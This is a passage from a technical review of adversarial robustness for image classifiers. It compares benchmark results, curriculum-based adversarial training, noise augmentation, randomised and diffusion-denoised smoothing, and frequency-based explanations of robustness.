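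For ImageNet at 4/255, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. The network is Swin-L, a transformer, with an addition called MeanSparse that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The 62.12% may be too high, because adaptive attacks have lowered the figures for other MeanSparse networks. On CIFAR-10, one fell by about two points and another by about three. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small images in 100 classes, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25%, so the record is 42.66%, held by a network without MeanSparse.

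### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. Bunzel's VanillaBench calculates the difference in accuracy for 186 RobustBench models, using published figures for ordinarily trained networks. It compares each robust model with the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset and with an ordinary network of the same design, or of a similar design if no figure exists for the exact one. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

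| Test | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Comparing robust models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, because the best ordinary classifiers are often newer designs or had more training data. Even in this comparison, the average robust model on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget misclassifies about 12.5% of clean images, more than twice the roughly 5% that its ordinary counterpart misclassifies.

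The comparison has some weaknesses. Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186 models, and the accuracy of a published baseline depends on how well it was trained. For an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, VanillaBench uses an accuracy of 96.0%, but RobustBench lists one with 94.78%. Many of the robust models were also trained on millions more images than their ordinary counterparts, so giving both the same data might widen the gap.

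The best robust models lose less clean accuracy than average. The 2024 record holder has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only about a point below RobustBench's ordinary network but almost six points below the best ordinary classifier. A system that blends the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one has the smallest gap to the best classifier on this test, at 4.27 points, and its robust accuracy is 68.06%.

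Researchers disagree about whether some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. If so, a robust network has to do without those patterns. But training on generated images improves clean accuracy substantially, which suggests that part of the loss comes from having too few training images. Harder datasets may need far more images, which could be one reason for the wide gaps on CIFAR-100.

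### Other norms, larger budgets and common corruptions

Adversarial training protects best against the kind of perturbation used in training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), a comparison of training methods, warns that a network may overfit to one type of attack. Such overfitting is likely because a network trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gets no examples of the large single-pixel changes that an ℓ2 budget allows.

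The design of the network affects how well adversarial training protects against types of attack not used in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ImageNet networks against ℓ∞ attacks only, then tested them against ℓ2 attacks and against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Transformers usually begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Replacing this stage with a few convolutional layers, which scan the image in small overlapping windows, improved robustness to both ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks.

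Resisting every kind of attack at once is much harder. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that counts the worst result across many attack types. By that measure, existing defences did worse than random guessing. This is possible because an attacker who exploits a weak spot can make a classifier wrong every time, while a random guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time whatever the attacker does.

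Protection can extend beyond the training budget. The updated two-pixel classifier would withstand changes of up to about 0.07 per pixel, although its training step used 0.03. But the training objective doesn't cover changes beyond the budget, so a network trained at 8/255 may not work at 16/255, and tests should include the larger budgets.

Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to help with common corruptions. However, in *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, adversarial fine-tuning made ResNet-50 networks better at handling structural changes to images but not changes in colour. The top two methods on RobustBench's corruption track use other approaches. One combines networks with most of their weights removed, and the other mixes images and adds noise during training.

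### Do robust networks categorise images as people do?

Earlier experiments showed that attacks on robust networks can change human judgements, which gave some reason to think that adversarial training makes networks see more like people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with images on which two robust networks strongly disagree.

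They used four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that one confidently classified as, for example, "lion" and the other as "container ship". They adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so the results contained object-like shapes. They produced three images for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people chose between the two classes and rated their confidence, with ten judging each image.

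A viewer's answer matched the majority choice of the other viewers about 85% to 87% of the time. On images designed around a particular network, that network's answers matched the viewers' between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Even when all ten viewers agreed, the networks matched them only about half the time.

The average over all four networks has to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always disagree and exactly one of them matches any given answer. The informative result is that none of the four stood out, since a single network could have scored much higher while the others scored lower. Simulations by Reznik and colleagues showed that a network with human-like category boundaries would have reached about 86%.

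A second test avoids this problem. The researchers gave the same images to 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make them. These networks matched individual viewers 67.3% of the time on average, while two viewers matched each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not match viewers more closely. In a broader comparison of 144 models, Hoak, Li and McDaniel found only a weak overall link between similarity to human vision and robustness under AutoAttack.

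The networks may still have done what they were trained to do, because adversarial training keeps the label stable within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated images lie outside that region. The study shows that a large gap remains between these networks and human judgement, but it included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training narrowed the gap.

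### Does adversarial training only patch individual failures?

Critics argue that adversarial training is a brute-force method that finds misclassified images one by one and corrects them. They say there are too many possible images for this to work with higher resolutions and more classes. In their view, human vision must work fundamentally differently, so developers should look for a better design instead of generating more adversarial examples.

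Salvatore and colleagues make a geometric version of the argument. Volume grows exponentially with dimension, so the high-dimensional regions they measured still contain an enormous number of meaningless images, even in the most robust networks. The scaling predictions and the low CIFAR-100 record also fit the critics' view that more of the same training will not be enough.

Adversarial training does more than correct individual images. Robust accuracy is measured on test images that the network never trained on, and AutoAttack includes methods that the training didn't use, such as Square Attack. The network must therefore have learned something general about small perturbations.

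Its record against adaptive attacks is also much better than that of most alternatives. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, as well as the AutoAttack result, and invites researchers to submit stronger attacks. For CIFAR-10 networks that use adversarial training without extra defensive components, the two figures differ by at most 0.13 points. Additions to such networks have held up less well:

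| CIFAR-10 model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Extra photographs, 2020 | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The 2024 network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| A 2021 network with a component based on differential equations | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The attack on the last model reused adversarial examples built against the same network without the added component. An accuracy figure that hasn't fallen is weaker evidence of robustness when few people have tried to lower it. Adversarial training also lacks the kind of mathematical guarantee that some noise-based methods provide. Still, researchers have attacked the network from Mądry and colleagues for years without getting its accuracy much below 44%.

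The critics' preferred alternatives have so far done worse. One multi-resolution defence was inspired by biology and avoided the extra computation that adversarial training requires, but its robust accuracy was only 11.3% when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues re-tested it with an adapted attack. The critics' objection is more convincing as a complaint about scope, because adversarial training teaches a network to resist a class of perturbations that the developer must choose in advance, and an attacker can choose a different one.

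## Does increasing attack strength gradually during training help?

Adversarial training usually attacks the network at full strength from the start, before it can classify even clean images. Several groups have instead begun with weak attacks and strengthened them during training. This is a form of curriculum learning, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues' 2009 proposal to train networks on easy examples before harder ones. All the curricula below still train on attacked images, so the fair comparison is with adversarial training at constant strength, not with an undefended network.

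Training on easy examples first is not always best, even without attacks. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) describes a test on CIFAR-10 images, each with a panel beside it. The panel was plain black in the easy half of the examples and contained a distraction in the other half. Putting most of the easy examples first and the remaining easy ones at the end worked better than putting them all first or all last.

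### What counts as hard?

An attack is usually harder to resist if it takes more steps, has a larger perturbation budget or continues after the predicted label has changed. Some images are also harder to defend because they are close to the decision boundary before any attack.

Attacks widen the gap between easy and hard images, and larger attack budgets widen it further. Suppose a two-class network scores "cat" 5 points above the other class on one cat picture and 0.5 points above it on another, and an attack can reduce either lead by 1 point. Confidence in "cat" falls from 99.3% to 98.2% on the first picture, and the loss rises by 0.01. On the second, confidence falls from 62% to 38%, and the loss rises by 0.50. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for a simple linear classifier, using the size of the loss gradient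 to measure difficulty.

### More attack steps

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Liu and Song (2018) measured difficulty by the number of PGD steps. The first lesson uses clean images, the next uses one-step attacks, and so on up to seven steps for CIFAR-10. A lesson ends when accuracy on held-out images, under every attack used so far, has not improved for ten passes through the data.

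The network tended to forget earlier lessons. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, one network classified almost all six-step examples correctly after lesson 7 but fewer than 10% after lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed examples from all earlier lessons into each batch. They also rounded every colour value to 4 bits before classifying a test image, reasoning that fewer possible inputs would leave the attacker fewer options.

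The full method reached 69.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 46.18% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 90.36%. The table shows the separate effects of the method's three parts, with the same network design throughout.

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Mixed attacks, no curriculum | 33.82% | 35.33% |
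| Curriculum only | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Curriculum and mixed attacks | 1.20% | 69.27% |

Without rounding, the curriculum alone did worse than adversarial training, and adding mixed attacks left almost no robustness. Rounding then appeared to raise robustness by 68 points. But rounding hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, as Athalye and colleagues had shown for similar defences. It also doesn't restrict the attacker much, because rounding to four bits leaves 16 brightness levels about 17 grey levels apart, and an attacker with a budget of 8 grey levels can push nearly any colour value into a neighbouring level.

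Each PGD attack in the tests also divided its budget equally among its steps, which made the steps too short. Tramèr and colleagues later found the same weakness in another defence. The forgetting was also a warning sign, because a network that resists nine-step attacks but fails against six-step ones has probably learned to handle only the examples that one particular attack produces.

Later tests support this reading. In *SAT*, Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2021) found gradient masking in the method and left it out of their comparisons. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a WideResNet with the method's rising number of attack steps. Its accuracy was 46.06% under 20-step PGD and 42.28% under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The network from Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% and 46.8% on the same tests, and its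 clean accuracy was ten points higher.

Wang and colleagues argue that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty, because extra steps can overshoot. They instead estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget:

c = ε Σ|gᵢ| − Σ gᵢδᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient at the attacked image and δᵢ is the change made so far. In the two-pixel example, if the loss is −s, the gradient is (−4, 3). If the attack has changed the pixels by −0.03 and +0.01, then c is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. Moving the second pixel to its limit of +0.03 brings c to zero. The method, dynamic adversarial training, stops each attack when c reaches a chosen value and lowers that value towards zero during training.

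Their WideResNet reached 48.70% accuracy under 20-step PGD, about three points higher than the network from Mądry and colleagues. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, it reached 47.27%, only half a point higher. But when Sitawarin and colleagues used AutoAttack and stopped training early for every method, a WideResNet-34-10 had 45.38% robust accuracy with dynamic adversarial training, compared with 49.72% with ordinary adversarial training.

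### Stopping near the decision boundary

PGD normally keeps altering an image after the classifier has mislabelled it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that this can change a cat picture so much that the network represents it much like a real dog. Training then has to separate examples whose representations overlap, which hurts clean accuracy.

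Friendly adversarial training stops PGD when the predicted label flips, or up to three steps later. It needs no preset schedule for increasing attack strength, because the attack takes more steps to flip the label as the network becomes more robust. It also needs fewer gradient computations than training with full PGD.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' network had 89.34% clean accuracy, two points more than the network from Mądry and colleagues, and about the same accuracy under 20-step PGD. Zhang's group concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also credits curricula with improving clean accuracy while preserving robustness.

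But the friendly training paper used only FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack a month after the paper first appeared. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, list AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10 networks. Friendly adversarial training has 87.97% clean accuracy and 47.48% robust accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training has 85.90% and 53.42%. Friendly training therefore gained about two points of clean accuracy but lost about six points of robust accuracy. Part of the change from the original paper's results comes from a better baseline, since Li and Spratling used early stopping.

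### SAT and the shape of the loss surface

Sitawarin and colleagues also stop attacks early, but they return to full-strength PGD before training ends. They use a curriculum because gradually increasing the difficulty might guide training towards a flatter region of the loss surface, where a small change in the network's weights raises the loss less. Researchers often associate flatter regions with better performance on new images, and larger perturbation budgets tend to make the surface sharper.

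They tried two measures of difficulty. H-SAT uses the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Computing it exactly for every image would take too long, so they estimate it by moving the weights slightly along the gradient. At each PGD step, H-SAT attacks only the images with the lowest curvature, and the share it attacks grows to 100%. But curvature can also be low when the network is confidently wrong, so an image with low curvature isn't always easy.

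P-SAT stops PGD once the classifier's highest confidence in any wrong class exceeds its confidence in the correct class by more than a limit, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. If an attacked cat picture gets 55% for "dog" and 35% for "cat", the gap is 0.20, so PGD would already have stopped with a limit of 0 but would continue with a limit of 0.5. At 1, the limit has no effect and P-SAT is ordinary adversarial training.

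The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The small network is a PreAct ResNet-20 and the large one is a WideResNet-34-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10, small | CIFAR-10, large | CIFAR-100, small | CIFAR-100, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.67 / 45.19 | 86.18 / 49.72 | 51.76 / 21.93 | 60.77 / 24.54 |
| TRADES | 80.50 / 45.77 | 88.08 / 45.83 | 54.73 / 20.17 | 58.27 / 23.57 |
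| H-SAT | 81.85 / 44.88 | 85.56 / 47.25 | 56.64 / 22.25 | 61.33 / 25.43 |
| P-SAT | 83.99 / 44.54 | 86.84 / 50.75 | 57.90 / 22.93 | 62.95 / 24.56 |

P-SAT improves clean accuracy by 0.7 to 6.1 points over adversarial training, with about the same robustness (robust accuracy changes by between −0.7 and +1.0 points). Extra computation doesn't explain this gain, because the networks all trained for 100 passes through the data and P-SAT was slightly faster than adversarial training. H-SAT took about 50% longer.

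The baselines in this comparison were weak, though. RobustBench lists TRADES at 53.08% robust accuracy on the same large architecture, seven points higher than here, and Li and Spratling got 53.42% from plain adversarial training. Both results are above P-SAT's 50.75%, with clean accuracy only one or two points lower. On CIFAR-10, other details of training seem to matter more for robust accuracy than this curriculum.

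The evidence for the smoothing explanation is also mixed. P-SAT reached the flattest region by two of the three measures that Sitawarin and colleagues used. But its accuracy was 2.33 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images, almost the same as the 2.42-point gap for adversarial training. H-SAT had a smaller gap, 2.08 points, despite its sharper surface. Flatness may therefore make training easier without explaining how well the network handles new images.

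### Training with large budgets

Curricula make a bigger difference when full-strength attacks prevent the network from learning. On MNIST with a budget of 0.45, ordinary adversarial training produced a network that gave every image the same scores and had 11.22% accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues tried other optimisers, learning rates and random starts, but none of these made ordinary adversarial training work at budgets of 0.35 or more. At 0.45, the curricula P-SAT and dynamic adversarial training reached 58.50% and 65.71% robust accuracy, respectively.

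On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, P-SAT at 16/255 raised clean accuracy from 49.10% to 72.20% and robust accuracy from 28.00% to 31.25%. H-SAT had the highest robust accuracy, 35.45%. But on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, P-SAT gained 11 points of clean accuracy and lost three points of robust accuracy. A curriculum can therefore make training work at a large perturbation budget where ordinary adversarial training fails, but it can leave the network less robust if ordinary training would have worked.

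Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit with friendly adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 failed when the perturbation limit exceeded about 15/255, while the friendly version could use larger limits. Friendly training of a larger network at 16/255 gave 49.86% accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255, nearly four points more than friendly training at 8/255. Those tests did not include AutoAttack either.

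A developer can also increase the budget itself. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) did this when adapting ordinary pretrained networks to new tasks. With a fixed budget of 4/255, one network's validation accuracy stayed below 5% for about 25 passes through a dataset of car models. Their schedule starts with clean images and then raises the budget steadily to its full value.

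They compared the two approaches on all 30 combinations of six pretrained networks and five datasets. At 4/255, the schedule improved clean accuracy in all 30 and robust accuracy in 21. For a Swin transformer learning to identify aircraft, clean accuracy rose from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. In the nine combinations where robust accuracy fell, the fixed-budget network had learned the task fairly well, with clean accuracy above 56%. For the same transformer on dog breeds, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 61.9% to 72.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 26.9% to 24.3%.

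Results for networks trained from scratch vary more. Ngnawé and colleagues cite studies in which gradually increasing the budget helped ResNets only a little but improved both clean and robust accuracy in vision transformers. Another study found gains only at a large budget, 24/255. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) combines a rising budget with a separate attack strength for each image, and reports that the combination improves clean and robust accuracy.

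### Should vulnerable images get weaker attacks?

Friendly adversarial training gives weaker attacks to images that are easy to attack. Li and Spratling argue that it should do the opposite. They measured each image's vulnerability by how much an attack raises its loss, and found that adversarial training makes vulnerability increasingly uneven across images. In one CIFAR-10 network, attacks within the budget succeeded on about 20% of training images. But the network still gave about 14% of them the same label however far the researchers moved them in the attack's direction, even when a person could no longer recognise them.

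Their method, ISEAT, gives the most vulnerable images the most protection. It penalises differences between the network's logits on the clean and attacked versions of an image, at full strength for the most vulnerable image in a batch and almost none for the least vulnerable. ISEAT also shifts the network's weights slightly in a harmful direction while computing the loss, so that training favours weights that still work well after small changes.

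On a WideResNet-34-10, ISEAT reached 56.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.1 points more than adversarial training, with about the same clean accuracy, but each batch took 18% longer. Most of the improvement came from the smoothing, not from treating images differently. In a separate comparison, robust accuracy was 56.20% when every image had the same penalty and 56.46% when the penalty was adjusted for vulnerability, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

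Lee and colleagues recommend making training less demanding on some hard images. They define an image as hard if the network often misclassifies it during training, which can happen because the image is unusual or has the wrong label. In their experiments, the network began to memorise hard images late in training, just as robust overfitting began. Removing hard images from the later part of training improved robust accuracy.

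Because the best cutoff is hard to find, Lee and colleagues keep the hard images but soften their labels. For a hard cat picture, the training target might be 80% "cat", with the rest spread over the other classes, instead of 100% "cat". This can be compatible with Li and Spratling's advice, because a mislabelled picture may have a high loss before any attack without being especially vulnerable to one. Curricula that simply save the hardest examples for last have a problem, since the network is most likely to memorise them then.

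## Does training on noisy or blurred images throughout help?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the developer has to attack every batch. Adding random noise or blur to the training images takes almost none by comparison. It makes networks much better at classifying noisy or blurred images, but that is different from making them resistant to an attacker.

### Noise augmentation

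In noise augmentation, the developer adds fresh random noise to each training image every time it is used, but adds none at test time. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a WideResNet this way on CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise of up to 0.1 per colour value, or about 26 grey levels. Its average accuracy on the common corruptions in CIFAR-10-C rose from 77% to 83%, and its accuracy on speckle noise from 70% to 92%. But accuracy fell from 90% to 72% on fog, from 82% to 57% on reduced contrast, and from 96.3% to 93.7% on clean images.

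Training on noisy images gave almost no protection against attacks in the MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues. The decision boundary can be close to an image even when noise rarely causes errors. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ then crosses it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ at 0.1, a typical noise pattern on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5. If 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, the boundary is only 0.23 away. If one copy in a million is misclassified, it is 0.48 away, still inside the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

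Real networks make far more than one error in a million. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise (σ = 0.15). It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. They argue that adversarial examples should be expected at error rates like these, and they suggest testing on noisy images as an easy way to check other defences. Several defences that relied on gradient masking did no better in noise than an undefended network, which fits the view that these defences had never moved the decision boundary.

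Some newer methods add noise inside the network. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares noise that follows the network's own patterns of internal activity with a baseline of plain noise augmentation. Noise based on patterns recorded while the network processed images with Gaussian noise gave about as much protection against white-box attacks as noise based on patterns recorded under attack. If the noise stays on at test time, the attacker needs to average gradients over many random draws, as with the randomised defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

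### Randomised smoothing

Noise gives a real guarantee when the classifier also uses it at test time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large the guarantee is. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a base network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
2. At test time, make many copies of the image, each with different noise of the same strength, and classify them all.
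3. Return the most common label, or abstain if the vote is too close.
4. To certify the answer, classify many more noisy copies and calculate a cautious lower estimate of p, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label.

If p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is about 0.32.

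The proof works because an attacker can only shift the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, a perturbation of length r lowers the winning class's share of the votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). With the numbers above, the winning class keeps at least 68% of the votes after a perturbation of 0.2, but a perturbation of 0.32 can lower its share to 50%.

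The two-pixel classifier from earlier, s = 4a − 3b, has a flat boundary, and the cat image with a score of 0.2 is 0.04 from it. With σ = 0.04, 84% of noisy copies get the label "cat", and the formula gives a radius of 0.04, which matches the actual distance. Smoothing didn't move the boundary here, because a vote over noisy copies gives the same labels as the linear classifier alone. In a deep network, the vote can also outweigh small regions around the image that get the wrong label.

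The guarantee holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented, apart from a small chance that the sampling misestimated p. Researchers usually set this chance at 0.1%. The guarantee covers only the vote, so a developer who trains on noise but classifies each image only once doesn't get it.

The guarantee also applies to ℓ2 length, and it is much weaker in ℓ∞ terms. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally reaches an ℓ2 length of 0.32 by changing each value by only 1.5 grey levels out of 255. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. If the attacker changes every value equally, that radius covers changes of only a third of a grey level, while the standard ℓ∞ budget is 4 grey levels. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who changes few values, since a radius of 1.0 covers any change of up to about 25 grey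 levels to 100 values.

Increasing σ gives larger certified radii but makes the noisy images harder to classify. Without any adversarial perturbation, the vote was right on 67% of ImageNet images with σ = 0.25 and on 44% with σ = 1.0. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius. Even if 10,000 copies all get the same label, a tester can conclude only that p is at least 0.9993 at the usual confidence level. The certified radius then can't exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25, however robust the classifier is.

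Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, point to two practical problems. Although the theorem applies to any base network, one trained only on clean images changes its labels so often in noise that few images get a useful radius. Tight certificates also take 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network for each image. Lin and colleagues replace most of these passes with a calculation that treats the network as linear around the image. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices, but the certificate then depends on how well the approximation holds across the full range of noise.

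Even for this purpose, training the base network on adversarial examples works better than training it on noisy images. SmoothAdv, another 2019 method, uses adversarial examples designed to change the vote. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 (the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5) from 43% to 57.6%.

### Removing the noise before classifying

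Training a classifier to cope with heavy noise lowers its accuracy, so a system can instead clean each noisy copy before classifying it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this with a diffusion model, which has already learned to turn noisy images into clean ones. They add noise to the image, run the denoiser once, pass the result to an ordinary classifier, and repeat this for the vote. Neither the denoiser nor the classifier needs retraining. The theorem still applies because the two together count as one base network.

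Diffusion models normally denoise in many small steps, but a single step gave better accuracy here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step uses all the information in the noisy image, and later steps add invented detail. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) similarly found that extra unguided steps make the votes less consistent.

On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous record, with 82.8% clean accuracy. The comparison isn't quite even because the pretrained models had used extra data. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 63.0% at a radius of 0.5, or 65.5% after fine-tuning. At a radius of 1.0, it certified 35.5% after fine-tuning, less than SmoothAdv's 38.3%. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies took about two minutes on a high-end chip.

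Much of the later work tries to correct the denoiser's mistakes. Any error in the denoiser's noise estimate changes the cleaned image by σ times that error, so heavier noise makes the problem worse. Suhyeok Jang (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, fine-tunes the classifier only on denoised images that still show the right object, using the classifier's confidence to pick them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, instead search for the noise that leads to the most damaging mistakes, then train the classifier on the results. They report record certified ℓ2 accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their search uses steps like those of PGD, so this noise-based method improved by adding a form of adversarial training.

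Another approach picks the noise level, σ, separately for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one vote to choose σ and a second to choose the label. The certified radius is the smaller of the two votes' radii, since an attacker could target either vote. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its first two rows use the best σ for each radius, so no single system achieves all the figures in them.

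| Method | σ | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, noise training | best for each radius | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | best for each radius | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Diffusion denoiser, run by Sun and colleagues | 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, run by Sun and colleagues | 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
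| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 0.5 or 1.0 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues' method beat the best earlier method of this kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed σ of 0.5 did better at each of those radii, and a fixed σ of 1.0 did better at 2.0. Choosing σ per image still lets one system give some guarantee across the whole range.

Certificates don't require noise. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) build networks whose outputs can't change faster than a known rate. If a two-class score is 0.2 and can change by at most 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.04 can flip the label. Certifying an image this way takes one pass through the network instead of thousands, with no chance of sampling error. Earlier networks of this type were small and did badly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion weights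 and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a radius of 1.0.

None of this comes close to a useful guarantee at the standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, which is 8/255. An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every perturbation within that budget, and Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75. The best adversarially trained network has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The certified figure is a lower bound on robustness and the adversarial training figure is an upper bound, so the true gap is smaller than these numbers suggest, but an ℓ2 certificate is still of little use to a developer who cares about ℓ∞ attacks.

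### What noise does to frequency preferences

Yin and colleagues used spatial frequency to explain why noise augmentation gives mixed results. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, while the signal in photographs is much stronger at low frequencies. Noise therefore obscures high-frequency fine detail first, and a network trained on noise learns to rely on coarse patterns.

To test this, they added a single wave pattern of fixed ℓ2 norm to each image and repeated the test for every frequency and direction. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation and adversarial training both made networks far more resistant at high frequencies but slightly less so at the lowest. This fits the corruption results, because fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies.

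The explanation has limits, because training on noise that matches a corruption's frequencies does not always prepare a network for that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%.

They also looked at the perturbations that PGD found. Those found against the ordinary network contained much more high-frequency content than photographs do, while those found against an adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. Several groups proposed JPEG compression to protect ordinary networks by removing high frequencies, but an attacker can then use other frequencies. The perturbations show only where PGD could cause errors most easily, and the wave tests had found weaknesses at nearly every frequency. One wave pattern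 of ℓ2 length 24, about 16 grey levels per value, lowered accuracy on ImageNet below 10% without being tailored to each picture.

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) showed that attacks can succeed while changing only low frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) used such attacks on the top defences from a 2017 competition. The adversarially trained ImageNet models were about as vulnerable as undefended ones. The attacks used a budget of 16/255, four times the current ImageNet standard, and their perturbations were visible. Newer adversarially trained networks should not have this weakness within their budget, since PGD and AutoAttack can use any frequency.

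There may also be no single range of frequencies to protect. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and design.

### Blur as a fixed filter

Gaussian blur of width σ, now measured in pixels, multiplies the strength of a pattern with spatial frequency f by

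exp(−2π²σ²f²)

With σ = 2, a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels (f = 0.05) keeps 82% of its strength, while one that repeats every 4 pixels (f = 0.25) keeps less than 1%.

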